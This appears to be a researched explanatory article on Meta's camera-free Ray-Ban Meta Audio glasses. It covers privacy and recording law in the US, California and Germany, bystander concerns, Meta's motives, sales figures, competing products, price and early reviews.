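Terms of service bind Meta and the wearer. Other people have to rely on laws about recording speech, which vary greatly from place to place.

Suppose someone wearing a Clubmaster is talking with a friend at a quiet café table, while two strangers talk at the next one. The wearer has secretly started a recording app on their phone and is using the glasses as its microphone.

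**US federal law.** The Wiretap Act allows people to record a conversation they take part in, unless they do it to commit a crime or another wrong, such as blackmail. The wearer may therefore record the friend. The wearer takes no part in the strangers' conversation, so recording it is illegal if the strangers can reasonably expect privacy. That is doubtful if they are speaking loudly in a full room. States can set stricter rules.

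Section 632 of California's Penal Code requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording. A violation can bring a fine of $2,500 and a year in jail, and the friend could also sue for at least $5,000. The law doesn't protect people who should expect someone to overhear or record them. In *Flanagan v. Flanagan* (2002), the state's Supreme Court treated a conversation as confidential if a participant reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording. The friend has a good case if they were talking at a quiet corner table, but a much weaker one if they were in a queue at the counter.

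In Germany, section 201 of the Criminal Code makes it a crime to record another person's private speech without permission, even for someone taking part in the conversation. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a fine. Two friends at a quiet table are normally speaking privately even though the café is open to the public, and so are the strangers, unless they talk so loudly that the whole room can hear. Playing the recording to someone else is also an offence.

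| Law | Recording the friend | Recording the strangers |
|---|---|---|
| US federal | Legal, unless done for a crime or another wrong | Illegal if they can reasonably expect privacy |
| California | Illegal without the friend's consent if the conversation is confidential | Illegal without their consent if the conversation is confidential |
| Germany | Illegal without the friend's consent | Usually illegal |

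None of these answers depends on the camera, so a wearer who secretly records the friend's speech breaks the same rules with an Aviator as with a Clubmaster.

All three offences require intent, so someone who asks the assistant about the pharmacy and happens to record a few words from the next table probably commits none of them. The company behind the assistant may still face claims. Apple paid $95 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle *Lopez v. Apple*, a California class action over recordings that its assistant Siri allegedly made after being activated by accident. EU data protection law also applies in Germany, since a recognisable voice is personal data.

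### Germany's ban on disguised devices

Germany also regulates the device itself. Section 8 of the TDDDG, its law on privacy in telecommunications and digital services, bans transmitting equipment that looks like an everyday object and is both particularly suited to and intended for secret listening or filming. Even owning such a device is illegal. In 2017 the Federal Network Agency used an earlier version of the rule against My Friend Cayla, a talking doll with a microphone and an unsecured Bluetooth connection, and told parents to destroy it.

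Glasses that pass for ordinary Clubmasters fit the first part of that description well. Meta has a defence on the second part, because it made the glasses for music, calls and an assistant that waits for a command. It has also sold camera glasses with microphones in Germany for years. But the maker of camera glasses can cite the capture light as evidence that recording isn't meant to be secret, and Ray-Ban Meta Audio has no capture light. On this narrow question, the model without a camera could be slightly harder to defend than the one with it, although the doll was a much clearer case than either because its connection was unsecured.

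### Can anyone tell an Audio pair from a camera pair?

The missing camera reassures a bystander only if they know it is missing. How easily they can tell depends on the frame.

The Clubmaster is easier to recognize as camera-free. Heaney points out that it looks unlike Meta's other smart glasses, so someone who knows the range can conclude that a Meta Clubmaster has no camera. That conclusion would no longer hold if Meta later put a camera in the same frame, and it doesn't help with another company's glasses in a similar style.

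The Burbank, which at 47 grams is a little heavier than the Clubmaster, is harder to recognise as camera-free. Heaney describes it as looking a lot like the usual Wayfarer without the camera and the light, so a bystander has to notice that they are missing. Both are small and easy to miss on a black frame. A person might make them out across a café table, but almost certainly not from the far side of a train carriage.

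Asking the wearer is simple but depends on an honest answer. A man who secretly films women has a strong motive to claim that his Wayfarer is "just the audio one", which wasn't plausible until Meta started selling an audio version.

### What a venue can do at the door

Venue staff have more options than a person on the street, since they can ask to hold the glasses and look at the front. The owner could also show them which model appears in the Meta AI app. Either check is quick for one visitor but would slow a queue of several thousand people outside a convention hall. Staff would also need to know all the current models.

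A simpler rule is to ban all smart glasses. The New York courts have effectively done this, since their ban includes eyewear with a microphone. That makes sense where secretly recording a witness's voice could do as much harm as filming them. At a swimming pool or in a changing room, the main concern is pictures, so operators could reasonably allow a Clubmaster, but only if their staff can recognise one.

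Someone who buys the Audio model to wear where camera glasses are unwelcome should still carry an ordinary pair, especially if they need prescription lenses.

### A choice for buyers, or protection for bystanders?

On the more favourable of two opposed readings, the camera-free model lets people have an assistant in their glasses without pointing a camera at everyone they meet. Kashif calls audio-only glasses "a good first step" towards getting rid of the "creep glasses" label. The model also gives other people something reasonable to ask for. For example, a host who doesn't want cameras at dinner can suggest the audio pair instead of asking a guest to go without glasses.

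On a critical reading, a man who wants to film women for TikTok will buy a model with a camera instead of the camera-free Clubmaster. Camera models remain on sale, and millions of older pairs are already in use. TechSpot also doubts that the new model will satisfy critics, because it can still pick up sound.

How much bystanders gain overall depends on what Audio buyers would have bought otherwise. If, out of 100 buyers, 40 would have chosen a Wayfarer with a camera and 60 would have used earbuds or nothing, there are 40 fewer cameras on people's faces but 60 more pairs of smart glasses with microphones that strangers have to wonder about. These numbers are invented, and nobody has published real ones. Heaney expects the model to appeal to buyers put off by the bad reputation of camera glasses. If those buyers would never have worn a camera anyway, their purchases remove very few cameras.

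Even the 40 fewer cameras would mostly have belonged to people who never meant to film a stranger, so removing them does very little about the secret filming that caused most of the anger. It still has some value, because careful owners also take pictures for the assistant that bystanders never agreed to, and nobody can take such a picture with a Clubmaster.

The critical reading is therefore more accurate for the public as a whole, and the favourable one for people who spend time with a particular wearer. A wearer's colleague, partner or child benefits every day from a pair that can't film. They also know which model it is, so the frames' similarity hardly affects them. Strangers in the street would benefit more if camera pairs became rare or easy to recognise, but Meta's current range suggests that neither will happen.

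### Muse Charm

Meta also announced Muse Charm the same evening, a tiny keychain gadget for talking to Muse, which complicates the answer. Gangwar says it appears to have a camera and suggests that it might answer questions about its surroundings. Meta gave few details and no price, and Gangwar expected it to start shipping in December 2026.

If the Charm really has a camera, someone wearing a Clubmaster could carry one to handle some of the visual requests that the glasses can't. They would have to take it out and point it, so bystanders would get a warning more like the one they get from a phone than from camera glasses. Meta didn't say whether the Charm has a capture light, or whether that light would come on for a visual request. A bystander who finds no lens on the glasses would also have to consider whether there is a Charm on the wearer's keys.

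## Why did Meta drop the camera from one model, and how has it been received?

Meta and EssilorLuxottica say they made glasses without a camera because people use Ray-Ban Meta mostly for sound. Much of the press calls the model a response to the "pervert glasses" backlash. Both explanations are probably partly right. The project almost certainly began before the summer of 2026, but the backlash gave Meta a good reason to want the glasses in shops that autumn. Early reviewers have mostly liked them.

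### The companies' explanation

The one reason the companies give for the model in their joint release on 24matins is that sound is still the most used feature of Ray-Ban Meta. They say this is partly because wearers can listen without shutting out their surroundings, but they give no usage figures.

The claim is easy to believe, since a podcast can last an hour and most videos last less than a minute, but how often people use a feature is a poor guide to how much they value it. A parent may play music through the glasses every day and film only at birthdays, yet have bought them to film birthdays. And if audio was already the favourite feature in earlier years, its popularity doesn't explain why Meta waited until 2026 to drop the camera from one model.

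Francesco Milleri, EssilorLuxottica's chairman and chief executive, partly answers that in the same release, saying the companies worked on Ray-Ban Meta Audio for years. Zuckerberg talks there about choice and says he wants everyone to find a pair that suits them. The companies expect to offer more than 100 styles of AI glasses by the end of 2026. A camera-free line widens the range much as a new frame shape or a lower price does.

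### The press's explanation

Henderson (2026), in *Meta responds to smart glasses concerns by ditching the camera*, presents the model as Meta's answer to its critics, and Kashif says it is meant to combat privacy concerns. Atallah (2026), in *Will Ray-Ban Meta's new audio-only glasses be enough to ease privacy concerns?*, mentions both the popularity of audio and growing scrutiny of cameras. Nicholas Sutrich also mentions both in Android Central's *Meta now has over 100 different AI glasses styles*, but says Meta is clearly "also responding to the privacy issues plaguing the brand".

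Hamish Hector, who attended a briefing before Connect, writes in TechRadar's *The Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses lose the cameras* that Meta didn't try to link the model to the backlash there. He still suspects a link because offices, pubs and courts had started to ban smart glasses.

Meta's silence is weak evidence either way, because advertising one pair as the solution to a privacy problem would have implied that its other glasses have the problem. Four days before the launch, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, was still defending the camera in a question-and-answer session on Instagram. He argued that a small number of bad actors should not shape the debate and that most people use the glasses much as they would a phone camera. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's CTO blames bad actors. Luna removes the camera*, replied that people can see a raised phone, and that a $2 sticker already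 defeats the safeguard against covering the capture light.

### What the timing supports

Milleri's account of a project lasting years fits the dates much better than the idea that Meta started it in response to the headlines of summer 2026. The criticism grew sharply after June, and Meta opened pre-orders on 23 September. By then the companies had designed two frames, fitted the electronics and prepared 23 combinations of colours and lenses, which is too much work for three months.

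Objections to the camera are older than that, though. Regulators questioned the capture light in 2021, and the Harvard students showed in 2024 that the glasses could help identify strangers. Meta could have begun a years-long project partly with those objections in mind. The 2026 backlash could also have influenced later decisions, such as the launch date or how many pairs to make.

Meta announced three Gen 3 frames and its cheapest camera glasses so far on the same evening as Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which suggests it isn't retreating from cameras. The audio model looks more like an extra product for people who would otherwise buy nothing from Meta, including those who dislike the camera and those whose employers forbid it. If so, the backlash matters because it made this group larger.

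### Does the backlash show in sales?

Sales growth has slowed sharply, but the available figures don't show how much of the slowdown the backlash caused. EssilorLuxottica (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue from wearables, which combine AI glasses and Nuance Audio hearing glasses, grew 20 percent from a year earlier, excluding changes in exchange rates. In March, Meta's glasses sales were more than tripling year over year. The two figures measure different things, but a Reuters report, KSL's *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, confirms that smart-glasses sales grew more slowly than earlier in the year.

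The timing fits the backlash, since the quarter covers the months when Meta was disabling tampered cameras and the nickname was spreading. Other causes fit as well:

- Sales in the summer of 2025 were already high, so the same number of additional pairs produces a smaller percentage.
- Meta's own-brand glasses, which were new that summer, are cheaper than most Ray-Bans and may have reduced the revenue per pair.
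- Some buyers probably waited for the new models in September.

In July, before most of the bans, Goldman Sachs had forecast that growth would weaken over the coming years, according to Libero 24x7's *EssilorLuxottica*. The bank expected this because of competition from Apple, Google and Samsung and because each year's sales would be harder to beat. The slowdown could therefore have happened without the backlash, though the backlash may have contributed. Comparing countries where the secret filming made headlines with countries where it didn't would be a better test.

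Growth has slowed, but revenue from wearables was still a fifth higher than a year before, in what was probably the worst summer for the glasses' reputation. The companies describe Ray-Ban Meta as the best-selling AI glasses in the world.

EssilorLuxottica's total revenue rose 9 percent to €7.49 billion, or 7.2 percent at constant exchange rates, beating the €7.36 billion analysts had expected. Its traditional business in eye care and medical technology grew by more than 6 percent. If that business and wearables make up the whole company, these growth rates imply that wearables brought in less than about a tenth of revenue a year earlier. The company can therefore report excellent overall results even when its AI glasses do only moderately well.

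Investors have been more nervous than customers. Before the results, EssilorLuxottica's share price had nearly halved since the company reached a record market value of €149 billion a year earlier. Analysts told Reuters that the fall began with concerns about governance and smart glasses, especially privacy and sales expectations. The shares then rose more than 14 percent in a day. The share price is an even less precise measure of the backlash than revenue, because some of the worry about smart glasses has other causes. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein see a continuing threat that smart glasses will disrupt the market for ordinary eyewear.

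These figures don't show how well Ray-Ban Meta Audio is selling. The quarter ended on 30 September and the glasses began to ship on 13 October, so the 20 percent growth includes almost nothing from them. The fourth-quarter results should be the first to include a meaningful number of pairs, but a single total for wearables would not show the Audio model's sales or how many buyers returned it.

### Other glasses without a camera

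Ray-Ban Meta Audio is new for Meta, but other companies had been selling camera-free audio glasses for years. In 2019, the headphone maker Bose launched Frames, sunglasses with open-ear speakers that started at $199, but it later discontinued them. Amazon introduced Echo Frames, which have its Alexa assistant built in, the same year and released a third generation in 2023.

The Bose and Amazon glasses weaken the argument that people want smart glasses for their sound. Bose had a strong reputation for sound and Amazon had a popular assistant, yet neither company's camera-free glasses became a mass product. Meta's earlier glasses did, and all of them had a camera.

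The comparison is imperfect because Meta also had the Ray-Ban name and EssilorLuxottica's shops, which the Audio model keeps. Assistants have also improved a great deal since 2019, when Alexa could set a timer or read out the weather. Meta AI can hold a conversation about almost any subject. Strong sales of the Clubmaster would suggest that Bose and Amazon lacked the right frames or a good enough assistant, while weak sales would suggest that the camera may have mattered more to buyers than their listening habits indicate.

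Even Realities makes a different kind of camera-free glasses. Its G1 and G2 show text in the lenses, such as directions or a translation, but have no speakers. A wearer can read notes from the display during a talk but would need Meta's glasses to listen to music. The Even Realities glasses were also much more expensive than Meta's, at $599 when they launched. Scott Younker notes in Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta Audio hands-on* that Even Realities' chief executive has spoken out against cameras on glasses.

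EssilorLuxottica, one of the two companies behind Ray-Ban Meta Audio, also makes its closest rival, Nuance Audio Plus. It launched these hearing glasses in mid-September, about a week before Connect, and describes them as more effective and easier to use than its earlier ones. Sutrich reports that Meta's Hearing Enhancement will come to all the new models and some older ones, and lists it as a $149 option for Ray-Ban Meta Audio. People with mild hearing loss can therefore expect to choose between dedicated hearing glasses and a general-purpose pair with hearing software.

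Google plans to release glasses with its Gemini assistant by the end of 2026. The designs it has shown include cameras, so they will compete more directly with the Aviator than with the Clubmaster. They could still help the Audio model if more workplaces ban camera glasses in response, or hurt it by making cameras seem normal.

### Is $349 too much?

Younker calls the glasses "Lighter, better looking but expensive". The Audio model is expensive compared with the Meta Adventurer, which has a camera and costs $100 less, but it has a Ray-Ban frame and longer battery life. Someone who doesn't care about the brand would do better with the Adventurer, unless they specifically want glasses without a camera.

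Good earbuds are the other obvious alternative. Apple launched the AirPods Pro 3 in 2025 at $249, with noise cancellation and hearing features. The Adventurer costs the same, while the Clubmaster with Hearing Enhancement costs about twice as much. Aldea (2026), in *When AI glasses could be a worthy headphones replacement*, accepts that glasses can replace headphones for calls, notifications and music, but doubts they are as good.

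The price looks better to someone who was going to buy Ray-Bans anyway. An ordinary Clubmaster costs roughly $180 in the United States, so the electronics add about $170, which is less than the AirPods cost. Prescription lenses cost extra in either frame. The battery adds a hidden cost because it will hold less charge after a few years, while an ordinary frame can last for a decade and take new lenses when the owner's eyesight changes.

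### Demonstrations in September

Sutrich tried the Audio glasses at Meta's Hearing Enhancement stand and said they were what anyone would expect from Meta's AI glasses without a camera. They have no features that the other new models lack. Sutrich would choose the Clubmaster over the Burbank for its looks.

Sutrich wore earplugs to imitate hearing loss and was impressed by how much easier the software made it to hear a Meta representative talking. The result is encouraging but limited, because earplugs make sounds quieter, while many people with hearing loss also struggle to tell similar speech sounds apart, which extra volume doesn't fully fix. Meta also chose the room and the person speaking. Sutrich would like to see how the feature works for someone with hearing loss.

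A demonstration is enough to judge the glasses' appearance and weight, and both Sutrich and Younker commented on their appearance. It can't show whether the frames start to pinch after six hours or how long the battery lasts.

### Reviews after days of wear

The first longer accounts appeared on 13 October, the day the glasses shipped. In Tom's Guide's *I've been testing Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses for 72 hours*, Caswell admits to being unimpressed at first. After wearing them for three days, Caswell considered dropping the camera "the absolute right call" and liked the glasses partly because they were not very exciting. Caswell's verdict after a week was still favourable, but the two articles count as only one tester's opinion.

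Bell called the Audio model's combination of ordinary looks, solid sound and longer battery life "a win for everyone". Five weeks later, Bell found Gen 3 only slightly better than other recent models, so the earlier praise is unlikely to reflect a general fondness for Meta's glasses.

Meta wants buyers to wear this pair all day, so comfort matters more than it does on glasses people put on to film something. Besides the adjustable temple tips, the glasses have nose pads that the wearer can adjust or swap, and hinges that open wider than usual to fit broad heads. Three days is long enough for a reviewer to notice a sore nose, but the glasses may fit other people differently.

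Bell's praise for the battery life is broadly consistent with Meta's 12-hour figure. An older test also gives some reason to trust the company's numbers. A reviewer for Which?, the British consumer organisation, tested Ray-Ban's claim that an earlier Ray-Ban Meta with a camera would last four hours, and found it almost exactly right while streaming. If the new rating is as accurate and refers to listening, the Clubmaster would last about three times as long as that pair.

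The same reviewer, however, found that sound leaked "quite significantly" at full volume, although Ray-Ban had promised that only the wearer would hear it. Music blared out in a quiet office when the reviewer tapped the glasses, and some passengers on the London Underground had seemed irritated that morning. The Audio model's speakers may be better, but they also leave the ear open, so some leakage is hard to avoid. In a silent office, a wearer will probably have to keep the volume low, and people at the next desk may overhear a caller with a loud voice.
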